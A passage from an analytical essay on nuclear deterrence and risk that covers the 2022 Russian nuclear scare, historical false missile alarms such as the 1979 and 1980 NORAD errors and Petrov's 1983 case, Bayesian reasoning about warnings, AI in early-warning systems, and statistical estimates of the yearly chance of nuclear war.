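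The next crisis may start at a higher level of conflict. Modi said afterwards that India would treat any terrorist attack as an act of war and would not give in to "nuclear blackmail". Pakistan has said it will treat any diversion of its river water as an act of war, and has announced a new rocket force modelled on China's. The Week's *A year after Operation Sindoor* (2026) describes the force as a way to fight longer with conventional weapons before considering nuclear ones. More conventional missiles would give Pakistan's leaders an alternative to nuclear use, but would also make it easier for them to start firing.

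### The nuclear scare of autumn 2022

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, SWP, a German research institute, judged nuclear use extremely unlikely as long as NATO stayed out and the Russian regime did not feel its existence was at stake. It also feared that Russia would use its nuclear arsenal to shield a conventional war of conquest, which is the stability-instability paradox on a much larger scale.

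By September Ukrainian troops had recaptured most of the Kharkiv region and were advancing on the southern city of Kherson. President Vladimir Putin announced the annexation of four Ukrainian regions and said he was "not bluffing" about using every means to defend Russian territory. *Competition in Risk Taking* (2022) explains that the annexation allowed Moscow to describe Ukraine's attempts to retake its own land as aggression against Russia.

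The journalist Bob Woodward reports that American officials then raised their estimate of the chance of Russian nuclear use from 5 to 10 and finally to 50 per cent. He writes that the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, read the intelligence "with dread", according to ABC News' summary, *US scrambled to urge Putin not to use nuclear weapons in Ukraine*.

The 50 per cent figure was probably conditional. *US Thought Risk of Russia Using a Nuclear Weapon Was at 50%* reports that Woodward ties it to the possibility that Ukraine would surround the Russian troops in Kherson. 112.ua's *Russia prepared to use nuclear weapons against Ukraine in 2022* summarises a New York Times report about an intercepted conversation in October, in which the Russian general Sergei Surovikin discussed using tactical nuclear weapons to stop Ukrainian forces from crossing the Dnieper and reaching Crimea. That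 report put the ordinary risk at 5 to 10 per cent, rising to 50 per cent only if Russian defences collapsed.

The condition makes a large difference to the overall risk. Suppose officials saw a 20 per cent chance of a collapse, a 50 per cent chance of nuclear use if it happened and a 5 per cent chance if it did not. The overall risk would be 14 per cent. That is still frighteningly high for a nuclear attack within a few months, but much lower than the figure in most headlines.

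American agencies had overheard Russian officers talking about nuclear weapons but had not seen the weapons move. The Arms Control Association's *Russian Officials Talk Nuclear War, U.S. Intelligence Says* reports that the Pentagon and allied agencies repeatedly found no sign of imminent use. Surovikin may have been discussing a plan that nobody intended to carry out. William Burns, then head of the CIA, took the danger more seriously. NBC Boston reported that he said in 2024 that there had been "a genuine risk", but that the United States should not be "unnecessarily intimidated".

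President Biden told Sullivan to contact the Russians and "tell them what we will do in response", and Sullivan spoke to two of Putin's advisers. Biden also warned Putin directly of "catastrophic consequences". In October Russia accused Ukraine of planning to set off a "dirty bomb", a conventional explosive that scatters radioactive material. Kyiv Independent's *Risk of Russia's use of nuclear weapons in 2022 was real* reports that American officials feared Moscow wanted a pretext for a nuclear attack. The newsletter *We know you are contemplating the use of tactical nuclear weapons* quotes a reported exchange in which the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, told his Russian counterpart that Washington knew Russia was considering tactical nuclear weapons. Burns repeated the warning to Russia's foreign intelligence chief in Ankara on 14 November, a few days after Russian troops had left Kherson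 city.

### Why Russia did not use a nuclear weapon

*The Fall Crisis of 2022* (Kühn, 2025) compared the main scholarly theories of why states refrain from using nuclear weapons. Kühn had no verifiable evidence from Moscow, and he found that all of the theories could explain Russia's behaviour to some degree. Deterrence and the nuclear taboo, the widespread belief that using nuclear weapons is unacceptable, stood out as explanations.

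If the American warnings deterred Russia, this may not have been nuclear deterrence. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, and no ally has promised to use them on its behalf. Biden did not say publicly what the consequences would be, and a large conventional attack on Russian forces would have been catastrophic enough. Russia might therefore have held back because it feared a conventional American attack, even if it did not expect a nuclear one.

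The taboo against using nuclear weapons could have restrained Russia through its partners. In November 2022 the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies that includes China and India, declared the use or threat of nuclear weapons "inadmissible". Putin needed both countries to keep buying Russian oil.

A simpler explanation is that the feared situation never arose. The Russian army retreated across the Dnieper in good order, so Putin did not have to choose between losing it and using a nuclear weapon. If so, the crisis did not really test either the warnings or the taboo. But Putin had to approve the retreat, and he might have done so partly because using a nuclear weapon looked worse. Only Russian records could settle this, for example by showing that he asked for a nuclear option and dropped it after the warnings. Kühn (2026), in *What We Know And What We Don’t Know About The Fall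 Crisis*, complains that scholars have paid the episode too little attention.

Russia's nuclear threats had mixed results. NATO has not sent troops to fight, but the United States ruled that out from the beginning, for several reasons. The threats did not stop Western governments from arming Ukraine or deter Ukraine, which was fighting for its survival.

### What Russia has tolerated since

In August 2024 the Ukrainian army occupied part of Russia's Kursk region. That November, Russia widened the conditions under which it might use nuclear weapons. They now include a conventional attack that threatens Russia's territorial integrity, and reports of a mass launch of missiles or drones across its border. On 21 November Russia fired a new ballistic missile at Ukraine and threatened countries that helped Ukraine strike Russian soil. Kyiv Post reported that the Institute for the Study of War, an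 American research group, judged at the time that these threats remained largely rhetorical.

Ukraine went much further on 1 June 2025, when drones hidden in lorries attacked several Russian air bases, including one in Siberia. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft. American officials estimated that the drones hit about 20 and destroyed around half of those. Russia had been using its long-range bombers to fire conventional missiles at Ukraine, but the bombers are also part of its nuclear forces. Putin answered with conventional strikes. The attack had not damaged Russia's missile silos or submarines, so he had no reason to fear that Russia could no longer retaliate against a nuclear attack.

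In an article published on 23 November 2026, Dmitry Medvedev, the deputy head of Russia's Security Council, wrote that Ukraine and NATO had already created situations in which Russia could consider a nuclear strike, but that Moscow had not yet seen a direct need for one. The Institute for the Study of War thinks the Kremlin uses Medvedev to frighten Western governments into restraining Ukraine, according to *Кремль використовує ядерну риторику, щоб змусити Захід зупинити українські удари* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. The institute also points out that Ukraine has been striking Russia intensively for years. Medvedev's article supports the institute's reading, because a threat becomes less believable when its author admits that the conditions have been met and Russia has not acted on them.

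Past restraint is a less reliable guide to how Putin would react to a much larger loss. The Ukrainian opinion article *Кремль лякає ядерною війною* ("The Kremlin frightens with nuclear war", 2026) tries to address this with historical examples. France lost Algeria after acquiring the bomb, the United States lost in Vietnam, and both superpowers failed in Afghanistan. None of them used nuclear weapons to avoid defeat. But those wars were far from the losing side's capital, whereas Russia claims Crimea as its own territory, and Putin has tied his rule to keeping it. In the formula, he would probably put *S*, the loss from holding back, much higher than Soviet leaders did in Afghanistan.

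Diplomacy in late 2026 has not reduced the danger much. The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces expired on 5 February. *Nuclear Norms in an Era of Renewed Nuclear Competition* (Woolf, 2026) suggested that governments could begin to repair the damage by reissuing old statements about the dangers of nuclear war. Trump, Putin and China's leader, Xi Jinping, did so on 19 November, when they reaffirmed that a nuclear war should never be fought (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026, *China and Russia release 'peace declaration' after Trump, Xi, Putin meeting*). Their declaration mentions neither Ukraine nor Taiwan (Croucher, 2026, *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*).

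Medvedev's article appeared four days later. Soon afterwards Trump's envoy Jared Kushner said that Putin had agreed not to use nuclear weapons in Ukraine, according to Meduza's *Jared Kushner says Putin has shown ‘restraint’ in Ukraine* (2026). Nobody can enforce such a promise. On 26 November a Russian diplomat, Dmitry Polyansky, accused NATO of rehearsing "a direct path to nuclear war" and of helping to attack Russian ships. *Russian Diplomat Warns Nuclear War ‘Inching Closer’ With NATO* (Lemon, 2026) reports that Ukrainian drones had hit a Russian cargo ship in the Gulf of Finland a few days earlier.

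A direct clash between Russia and NATO now looks like a more plausible route to nuclear war than a deliberate strike on Ukraine. *STRATDELA #48* (STRATDELA Newsletter, 2026), which is sympathetic to some Russian complaints, singles out renewed proposals for NATO to enforce a no-fly zone over western Ukraine. NATO pilots would then shoot down Russian missiles and perhaps aircraft, which both sides have avoided since 2022.

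### When the attacker has no nuclear weapons

Ukraine is one of several countries without nuclear weapons that have attacked a nuclear-armed one. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in October 1973, when Israel almost certainly had a few nuclear weapons, and Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982. Iran fired about 300 drones and missiles at Israel in April 2024, after an Israeli air strike on its consulate in Damascus. It fired about 200 ballistic missiles at Israel that October and hundreds more in June 2025, during a war that Israel began. It attacked Israel again in 2026.

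None of these attacks was a deterrence failure in the narrow sense, but they could still be failures in a wider sense if the defender's nuclear weapons were supposed to prevent them. Nuclear deterrence seems never to have been meant to cover the Falklands War or the 1973 Arab-Israeli war. Britain had never threatened a nuclear attack over the Falklands, 8,000 miles away, and such a threat would have been absurd. In 1973 Israel had not admitted to having the bomb. Egypt and Syria attacked land that Israel had captured six years earlier, and Egypt's army planned to take only a strip beside the Suez Canal.

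Iran's attacks are harder to excuse in this way, because its missiles landed in Israeli cities. But Iranian leaders could reasonably expect that Israel would not use nuclear weapons in response to missiles it was mostly shooting down. They also had reason to retaliate, since a government that ignored repeated air strikes would look helpless at home and abroad. If Israel's arsenal is meant to protect the country from destruction, it has not failed, but it has not been tested either, because Iran has never had the means to conquer Israel.

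Nuclear threats have failed most clearly when governments extended them to conventional attacks. Pakistan claimed that its full-spectrum deterrence would discourage Indian attacks of any size, but India bombed it in 2019 and 2025. Russia added mass drone attacks to its list of possible reasons for nuclear use, but Ukraine kept sending drones. The United States also counts on its nuclear forces to help deter major non-nuclear attacks. An adversary that has watched India and Ukraine may doubt that the United States would use nuclear weapons in response to a non-nuclear attack, while still believing that it would use them if an American city were attacked with nuclear weapons.

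## False alarms and the people who judged them

In the 18 months to June 1980, the American missile warning system detected 147 possible threats to North America, about one every four days. None was an attack. US senators Hart and Goldwater published the count in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), after a run of false alarms had twice sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. They explain that other things in the atmosphere and on the ground can look like a rocket engine to the satellites' heat detectors. A satellite sensitive enough to catch every launch will also react to many of these.

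Duty officers discussed each detection by telephone from four command posts: NORAD in Colorado, Strategic Air Command in Nebraska, the Pentagon, and the Pentagon's backup site in Maryland. If a threat looked possible, a "threat assessment conference" brought in senior commanders and began measures to protect the forces. A "missile attack conference" would have brought in the president.

| Type of conference | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
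|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

The four threat assessment conferences had different causes. In October 1979 a radar in Oregon mistook a falling piece of an old rocket for a submarine-launched missile. In November a simulated attack got into NORAD's live computers. In March 1980 the Soviet navy fired four missiles in a training exercise, and one seemed for a time to be heading towards the United States. In June a computer chip failed. The period may not have been unusual, since Odom (1978) told the White House in *Daily Report Item* that three such conferences had already taken place by June of that year.

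William Odom, a military aide at the White House, took the call about the falling rocket at four in the morning. He called the experience "chilling" and wondered how to use the four or five minutes he thought were left, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

### The simulated attack of November 1979

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a mass Soviet missile attack. Its staff had been testing software that simulated such an attack, and the simulation had accidentally appeared on the live display. The computers then automatically sent it to other command centres.

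Harold Brown, the defence secretary, explained the false alarm to President Jimmy Carter in a memorandum attached to *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979). Within a minute, officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon had noticed that NORAD's display showed more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles, but the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected none. A threat assessment conference judged the alarm false in less than six minutes.

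By then ten fighters and the president's airborne command post had taken off, the latter without the president aboard. Accounts differ on how far the nuclear forces were alerted. Kimball (2019) writes that American bombers and missiles went on full alert, while Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* repeats a newspaper report of a low-level alert at missile bases. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that nobody had raised the alert level of any nuclear force. Brown had a department to defend, but he was writing in secret to a president who could have checked his account.

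Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (National Security Archive, 2012) calls that account a distortion. In a March 1980 letter, which the archive has published, NORAD's commander admitted that four months of tests had not reproduced the failure. He did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing but was refused for lack of money. After the alarm, the government spent $16 million on a test centre away from the live system, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO. This was a sound fix even though the fault had not been fully diagnosed, because a simulation cannot reach a computer that has no connection to it.

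The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote privately to Carter that the false alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". The Americans replied that his message was "inaccurate and unacceptable". Marshal Shulman, the State Department's senior adviser on Soviet policy, thought the reply insulting and was troubled by official complacency about false alarms. Brezhnev's concern was reasonable, because Soviet officers who saw American forces preparing to survive an attack might think the United States was starting one. Reporters later asked the Pentagon whether a false alarm could set off such a chain reaction, and an official could say only that he hoped Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

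### The chip that added twos

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were working. The messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In the early hours of 3 June 1980, a faulty 46-cent chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos.

Strategic Air Command's screen showed two submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed 200. The duty controller sent the bomber crews to their aircraft and told them to start the engines. NORAD said it had detected nothing. Its own screens received their data by another route, so nobody there could see the false messages NORAD was sending. The crews soon shut down their engines but stayed in the aircraft.

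The screens then showed missiles again. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memorandum from Brown to Carter, records that Strategic Air Command's display showed 2,020 land-based missiles. The Pentagon's display then showed 200 submarine-launched missiles, followed by 220 land-based missiles that had supposedly already landed.

Hart and Goldwater found that all the command posts recognised the data as false within minutes. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers changed in ways they would not in a real attack, and the posts were seeing different attacks. Even so, the alert lasted 33 minutes. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference after everyone had decided the data were wrong. This caused an airborne command post in the Pacific to take off, although NORAD had by then found no threat.

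The senators say the officer wanted to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no attack. Podvig (2023), in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, finds this far too generous. He thinks the officers kept following checklists that had no instructions for when they didn't trust the machine. His explanation fits the sequence better, since a conference that leads to aircraft being launched is an unlikely way to tell everyone there is no attack.

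The same chip had already caused a six-second false display on 28 May. After the alarm on 3 June, engineers kept the computers in the same configuration to find the fault and installed a program to detect it. On 6 June the error returned, the program failed to detect it, and the bomber crews started their engines again. GAO counts the 6 June alarm as another threat assessment conference, but the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written that day, places it below that level.

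NORAD then changed the line-check message so that it no longer looked like an attack warning. It also added software to catch errors in outgoing messages and a screen that showed its staff what they were sending. Strategic Air Command's duty officer had been under orders to alert the crews at any sign of an attack, but now usually had to check NORAD's warning against the sensor data first.

Robert Gates, a later defence secretary, wrote that Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then rang again to say there were 2,200. By Gates's account, Brzezinski was a minute from calling the president when Odom rang a third time to say that other warning systems had seen nothing. The National Security Archive dated the calls to November 1979, but Kimball dates them to the night of 3 June. Kimball is probably right, because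 the June alarm began at 2:26 a.m. in Washington and its false counts of 200 and 2,020 missiles add up to about 2,200. If Gates's second-hand account is accurate, the alarm nearly reached Carter even though nobody had called a missile attack conference.

### Petrov's five missiles

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, when Soviet satellites reported five American missiles. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had set off the detectors. Tension was high, partly because the United States was about to place new missiles in Europe (Forden, Podvig and Postol, *False alarm, nuclear danger*, 2000). Petrov judged the alarm false because he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and because he did not trust the new satellite system.

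The BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013) makes two doubtful claims: that Soviet protocol was to retaliate, and that Petrov broke his instructions by not reporting the missiles. *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020), from the PIR Center, a Russian research institute, points out that a duty officer's job was to report, while a higher headquarters compared the satellite data with radar. Petrov told a Russian news agency that he rang his command within two minutes to say that the computer had failed. The system also sent such alarms to higher command automatically, and there were several levels of command between his bunker and any decision to fire.

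Historians disagree about what Soviet leaders would have done after a confirmed warning. There is good evidence that their forces planned to wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before retaliating. If so, a satellite error alone could not have started a war. But Blair believed that both superpowers had prepared to launch on warning. If he was right, Soviet leaders would have had only a few minutes between when radar should have detected the missiles and when they were due to land.

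The PIR Center goes too far in calling the night routine. Its main witness, a retired general, said that the satellites had only just entered trial service and that the inexperienced officers were completely surprised, so a confident message from Petrov that the attack was real could have misled his superiors. He deserves credit for good judgement under pressure, although the popular claim that he alone prevented a nuclear war is true only if every later check would have failed. The Soviet Union later reduced the risk of the same mistake by comparing the data with data from a satellite in a different orbit.

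### A research rocket, a phone alert and a stray missile

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large rocket from northern Norway to study the northern lights. Norway had notified the Russian government weeks earlier, but nobody told the radar crews, who saw an object climbing like a missile from an American submarine. A single missile could have been the start of a larger attack, because one nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere could blind Russian radars.

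The warning reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Operators kept tracking the rocket and saw that it was flying away from Russia. It landed near Spitsbergen about 24 minutes after launch. No other false alarm is publicly known to have gone so far up a chain of command, though Yeltsin had reason to make himself look decisive because his war in Chechnya was going badly. Norway and Russia improved how they passed on launch notices. Washington and Moscow also agreed to build a joint centre for sharing warning data but never opened it.

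The false alarm in Hawaii on 13 January 2018 began with an unannounced drill, not a sensor error. A supervisor at the state's emergency agency played a recorded message that included the word "exercise", but also the sentence "This is not a drill." An employee believed the attack was real and sent a warning of an incoming ballistic missile to phones across Hawaii. The US military confirmed within minutes that there was no missile, but the state had no cancellation message ready and took 38 minutes to send one. It later prepared such a message and required two people to approve an alert. The agency had no link to the nuclear forces, so the alarm mainly endangered frightened residents.

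In the third case, on 9 March 2022, an Indian air force crew accidentally fired a real missile during maintenance. The missile, a supersonic BrahMos cruise missile with no warhead, flew about 124 kilometres into Pakistan and crashed near the town of Mian Channu without killing anyone. Pakistan's air force tracked it but did not shoot it down or fire back. India did not use the military hotline to warn Pakistan and took two days to admit the mistake. It later dismissed three officers for failing to follow procedures and said it had reviewed those procedures. The two countries have agreed to notify each other before testing ballistic missiles, but not cruise missiles.

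### Why the same alarm means more in a crisis

An officer who sees an alarm has to judge how likely it is to be real, which depends on how likely an attack was before the alarm. Suppose the chance of an attack on a given day in calm times is 1 in 100,000, and the sensors detect 99 per cent of attacks and give a false alarm on one day in 1,000. Over 100,000 such days there would be about one attack and 100 false alarms, so an alarm would have about a 1 per cent chance of being real.

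Suppose that a crisis raises the daily chance of an attack to 1 in 100. Over 100,000 such days, the sensors would detect 990 attacks and still give only 99 false alarms. An alarm from the same equipment would then have a 91 per cent chance of being real.

The calculation uses Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability in the light of new evidence. If *a* is the daily chance of attack, *d* the chance that the sensors detect an attack and *f* the chance of a false alarm on a day without one, the chance that an alarm is real is

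*ad* / (*ad* + (1 − *a*)*f*).

A second sensor makes it much easier to tell a false alarm from a real attack. The last column of the table shows the chance of a real attack if separate radars, which also detect 99 per cent of attacks, have had time to detect the missiles and have found nothing. All the figures are illustrative.

| Daily chance of attack before the alarm | Chance that a satellite alarm is real | Chance if the radars then see nothing |
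|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 (calm) | 1% | 0.01% |
| 1 in 1,000 (tense) | 50% | 1% |
| 1 in 100 (severe crisis) | 91% | 9% |

In calm times, if the radars detect nothing, the chance of a real attack is one in 10,000, and an officer can safely go back to work. In the severe crisis, the same evidence leaves a chance of about one in 11. The alarm is still probably false, but no president could ignore it. The president may also have to decide before the radars have had time to detect anything, when the estimated chance of a real attack is still 91 per cent.

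A crisis may also produce more false alarms, because both sides fly more aircraft, move more forces and perhaps test more missiles. If false alarms became ten times as frequent, occurring on one day in 100, an alarm in the severe crisis would have only a 50 per cent chance of being real. Each alarm would be weaker evidence of an attack, but officers would face ten times as many false ones.

The record fits this reasoning fairly well. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* suggests that low tension helped people doubt the alarm of November 1979. At the time of the 1995 alarm, Russia and the United States were on better terms than they had been for decades. India and Pakistan were observing a ceasefire when an Indian missile landed in Pakistan in March 2022, and the same missile might have looked very different during the fighting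 of May 2025. Many Hawaiians believed their alert partly because North Korea had recently tested missiles that could reach them.

Petrov's case is an exception, because he doubted the alarm at a tense time, weeks before Able Archer. The number of missiles an alarm shows can matter more than the tension at the time. Suppose half of all false alarms show only a handful of missiles, but only one real attack in 100 would begin that way. Seeing five missiles in a severe crisis would then lower the estimated chance of a real attack from 91 per cent to about 17 per cent.

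### Whether the record shows safety or luck

Brown told Carter in 1980 that there was "no chance" of anyone taking an irretrievable step because of a false computer warning. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the United States had in no way come close to nuclear war, because people had corrected the computer's error and many more steps would have been needed before any bomber flew to a target. An opinion article in Warrior Maven makes the same case today and stresses that no missile attack conference has ever taken place.

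This confidence is largely justified for the errors of November 1979 and June 1980. Both arose in the computers and messages downstream of the sensors, so officers could check the satellites and radars and see that nothing was coming. The designers had given the command posts direct access to some of the sensors for this purpose.

An error in the sensors is harder to catch. When the radar in Oregon reported a missile in October 1979, it appeared to be only minutes away, which left little time to check the report against other data. GAO warned that false reports of this kind could happen again, because nobody can design a system for every exception. All the well-documented American alarms of 1979 and 1980 came on days when nobody expected an attack, so the officers' success is weak evidence of how they would do in a crisis like that of 1962.

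The claim that the system is safe also assumes that its faults are corrected after errors, but this happened unevenly. Charles Bowsher, who ran GAO, told Congress in *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* (1985) that NORAD had fixed the faults of 1979 and 1980, but that false events had not stopped. He added that NORAD's computers and those at the other command posts could produce different assessments from identical data. The air force had known this since 1980 and had resolved only about half of the differences. New computers promised for 1987 would not arrive until 1992 at the earliest. Bowsher also said that the earlier alarms had brought American forces "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". That is fair if it refers to bombers taking off, but nothing in the record suggests that anyone was about to fire a missile.

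Officers who compared a warning with the sensors and rejected it were exercising control, even if they took too long. Some writers treat these episodes as proof that the world survived by luck, but Pelopidas defines an outcome as lucky when neither deterrence nor control explains it. Sagan's argument that accidents arise from unforeseen combinations better explains where luck came in. In March 1980 the Soviet navy's training launch set off real sensors. It was chance that the launch didn't take place 11 weeks later, on the night of the faulty chip, when officers would have seen hundreds of missiles on their screens and a genuine launch on their satellites.

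Luck mattered most in India's accident. No safeguard stopped the missile after launch, and it could have hit a town or an airliner. Pakistan chose restraint, but that choice was easier because the missile had killed nobody.

Officers may also dismiss a real attack as another false alarm, a danger that people who worry about accidents tend to mention less. After the third false alarm in ten days, Brown was determined that officers should not become so used to them that they ignored a real attack. Hart and Goldwater wondered whether the command posts could have handled a real attack that began with stray data. Stricter tests for alarms reduce false warnings but make officers more likely to dismiss a true one. This trade-off matters less to a country whose submarines can retaliate later, because its leaders lose little by waiting.

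### What artificial intelligence could change

The United States is replacing much of its nuclear command network, and the Pentagon is studying how artificial intelligence could combine data from satellites, radars and other intelligence sources. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, sees benefits in this. Software could compare the heat of a suspected launch with records of earlier missiles, or notice that a sensor is behaving oddly. In 2024 Northrop Grumman was already developing a program for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to weed out false missile tracks.

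Software like this might well have caught the falling rocket of 1979 or the sunlit clouds of 1983. Suppose it reduced false alarms from one day in 1,000 to one in 10,000 without missing more attacks. In calm times the chance that an alarm was real would rise from 1 to 9 per cent. Officers would face far fewer alarms and would be right to take each one more seriously, but ten in every 11 would still be false. An officer who had not seen an error for years might forget that most alarms are false. The duty officers of 1979 had more practice, because they had to assess a possible threat every five days or so.

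Agahi worries most that people will rely too heavily on the software, which may recognise a launch but lack the political context needed to judge whether it is a threat. Agahi cites the US strike on a school in Minab during this year's war with Iran, which killed more than 150 people, as a warning about acting on intelligence that nobody has properly checked. Choosing targets differs from detecting missiles, but both put people under pressure to accept a quick answer.

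In *Folly, Persuasion, and Deceit*, Calabria (2026) argues that better software could make this worse, because a system that rarely makes mistakes is more convincing when it is wrong. Calabria also fears that leaders will trust an AI's assessment that an enemy's nuclear forces are vulnerable, and strike first. Such an error would be a false reassurance rather than a false alarm, and radar operators could not correct it.

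Podvig doubts that keeping a person in charge is enough. In June 1980, the officers could see that the sensors had detected no attack, yet they still took a screen of random numbers seriously. He asks what they would have done with a sophisticated AI assessment, especially if NORAD could not explain how the software had reached it.

If AI software merges satellite and radar data into a single assessment, officers may no longer notice when one sensor indicates an attack and the other does not. In November 1979 and June 1980, officers recognised the false data within minutes because they could compare NORAD's computer output with data directly from the sensors. Engineers could preserve that check by showing the raw sensor readings beside the AI's assessment, on equipment that does not depend on the same software.

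## What eighty-one years without nuclear war can prove

No war, crisis or false alarm since August 1945 has led to the use of a nuclear weapon, and defenders of deterrence often cite this record as proof that it works. The record is good evidence that the risk in a typical year is not very high. But it is too short to distinguish a small risk from a tiny one, and it is even weaker evidence about the risk in a crisis.

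### What the quiet years rule out

Suppose the chance of nuclear use is the same every year, and call it *p*. The chance of a year without nuclear use is 1 − *p*, and the chance of 81 such years in a row is (1 − *p*)⁸¹. The table gives the second figure for several values of *p*, along with the chance of at least one nuclear attack in the next century.

| Yearly risk | Chance of 81 quiet years | Chance of nuclear use within a century |
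|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 92% | 10% |
| 1% | 44% | 63% |
| 3.6% | 5% | 97% |
| 10% | 0.02% | Almost 100% |

If the risk of nuclear war had been 10 per cent a year, the odds against 81 years without one would have been about 5,000 to one. Statisticians often reject a hypothesis if the actual outcome would have had less than a 5 per cent chance under it. By that standard, the record rules out yearly risks above about 3.6 per cent.

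The record does much less to separate the lower annual rates, because eighty-one years without nuclear war are only about twice as likely at 0.1 per cent as at 1 per cent. Someone who began by thinking those two rates equally likely would now be 68 per cent confident in the lower one, and would need about 325 quiet years in all to become 95 per cent confident. The difference matters because the chance of nuclear use over a century is about 10 per cent at the lower rate and 63 per cent at the higher one. The higher rate averages one nuclear attack a century, but the chance of at least one is below 100 per cent because some centuries would have several and others none.

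### When the danger comes in crises

The risk of nuclear war has varied widely over time. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, the Stanford engineer Martin Hellman estimates that the worst month of the Cuban missile crisis probably contained more than 10 per cent of all the nuclear risk since 1955. Over the 66 years he counted, that would make it about 80 times as dangerous as the average month. He still uses a constant rate for the future because nobody knows when the next such month will come. That is reasonable for a long-run average, but it does not help a president who is already in a crisis.

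If the risk of nuclear war is 0.1 per cent in nine years out of ten and 9.1 per cent in the tenth, when tensions are high, the average is 1 per cent a year. A government that relied on that average in a tense year would underestimate the danger by a factor of about nine.

If nearly all the danger comes from serious crises, the number of crises matters more than the number of years. The next table applies the same 5 per cent standard to crises, treating each as equally dangerous.

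| Serious crises survived | Highest risk of nuclear use per crisis that the record allows |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |

The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 alone rules out almost no estimate of how likely a crisis is to lead to nuclear use. Adding the 1973 alert, the Kashmir crises and the autumn of 2022 might bring the count to ten crises, but a one-in-four chance of nuclear use in each would still be consistent with the record.

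### Multiplying the steps to war

Smaller failures can reveal a danger even when there has been no disaster. Concorde, the supersonic airliner, had no fatal crash until July 2000, when a tyre burst, a piece of it ruptured a fuel tank, the fuel caught fire and the aircraft came down. The fleet had made so few flights that this one crash turned it, statistically, from the safest airliner into the most dangerous. Hellman points out that Concorde's tyres had been failing ten to a hundred times as often as those of other airliners, and that more than a tenth of the failures had punctured a tank. Engineers could have combined these figures with estimates of how often a punctured tank would lead to a fire and a crash, and seen the danger in advance.

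Hellman first applied this method to nuclear war in 2008, considering only wars that might grow out of a crisis over Cuba. *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis*, one of his Stanford course handouts, explains the estimate step by step.

| Step | Hellman's estimate | Risk up to this point |
|---|---|---|
| Something happens that could cause a Cuban crisis | Three times in 50 years | 6% a year |
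| It does cause a crisis | One in three | 2% a year |
| Someone uses a nuclear weapon | 10–50% | 0.2–1% a year |
| Full-scale nuclear war follows | 10–50% | 0.02–0.5% a year |

The three events were the placing of American missiles in Turkey, President Reagan's threat in the 1980s to blockade Cuba again, and the later American plan for missile defences in eastern Europe. Only the first led to a major crisis. Hellman calls his result a lower bound because it leaves out every other way a war could start. He compares the risk to that of living among 200 to 5,000 nuclear power plants.

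The last two steps depend on judgement. Kennedy put the odds of war in 1962 at between one in three and even. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put them at one in 100, and another adviser, Douglas Dillon, saw no real risk of a nuclear exchange. Hellman discounted both advisers' estimates because they did not know about the Soviet nuclear torpedoes and battlefield weapons. That is a sound reason to raise their estimates, but it does not justify 10 per cent as the minimum. If Bundy's figure were the minimum, the final range would begin at 0.002 per cent a year, and its highest figure would be 250 times its lowest instead of 25 times. The result is a lower bound only if the figures for Cuba are not too high.

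Another possible error would make the result too low. If Kennedy meant full-scale nuclear war, the fourth step discounts his estimate a second time. Hellman noticed this but kept the step to avoid seeming alarmist.

By 2021 Hellman was arguing more simply that a yearly risk of 10 per cent was too high, because a war would almost certainly have happened by now. He thought 0.1 per cent was too low, because the world could then expect to last about 1,000 years and survive about 15 crises like 1962, assuming one every 66 years. That left 1 per cent, by which he meant anything from a third of 1 per cent to 3 per cent. *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Hellman, 2022) reports that William Perry, a former US defence secretary with a doctorate in mathematics, agreed with the figure.

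The upper limit is sound, but the lower one depends on how dangerous a crisis like 1962 is. If each such crisis carries a 10 per cent risk of war, the chance of surviving 15 of them is 21 per cent. If the risk is 1 per cent, as Bundy estimated, the chance is 86 per cent. Hellman claims only that the risk in 1962 was above 10 per cent. At exactly 10 per cent, one such crisis every 66 years would add about 0.15 percentage points to the average yearly risk, and the rest of his 1 per cent would have to come from events he considers much less dangerous. Kennedy's odds would bring the average to between 0.5 and 0.8 per cent, much closer to Hellman's figure.

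In October 2022 Hellman judged that the war in Ukraine had raised the risk of nuclear war to about 17 per cent a year, the same as one round of Russian roulette. More than four years later there has been no nuclear war. But at that level of risk, the chance of avoiding one for four years is 48 per cent, so this does not clearly disprove even so high an estimate.

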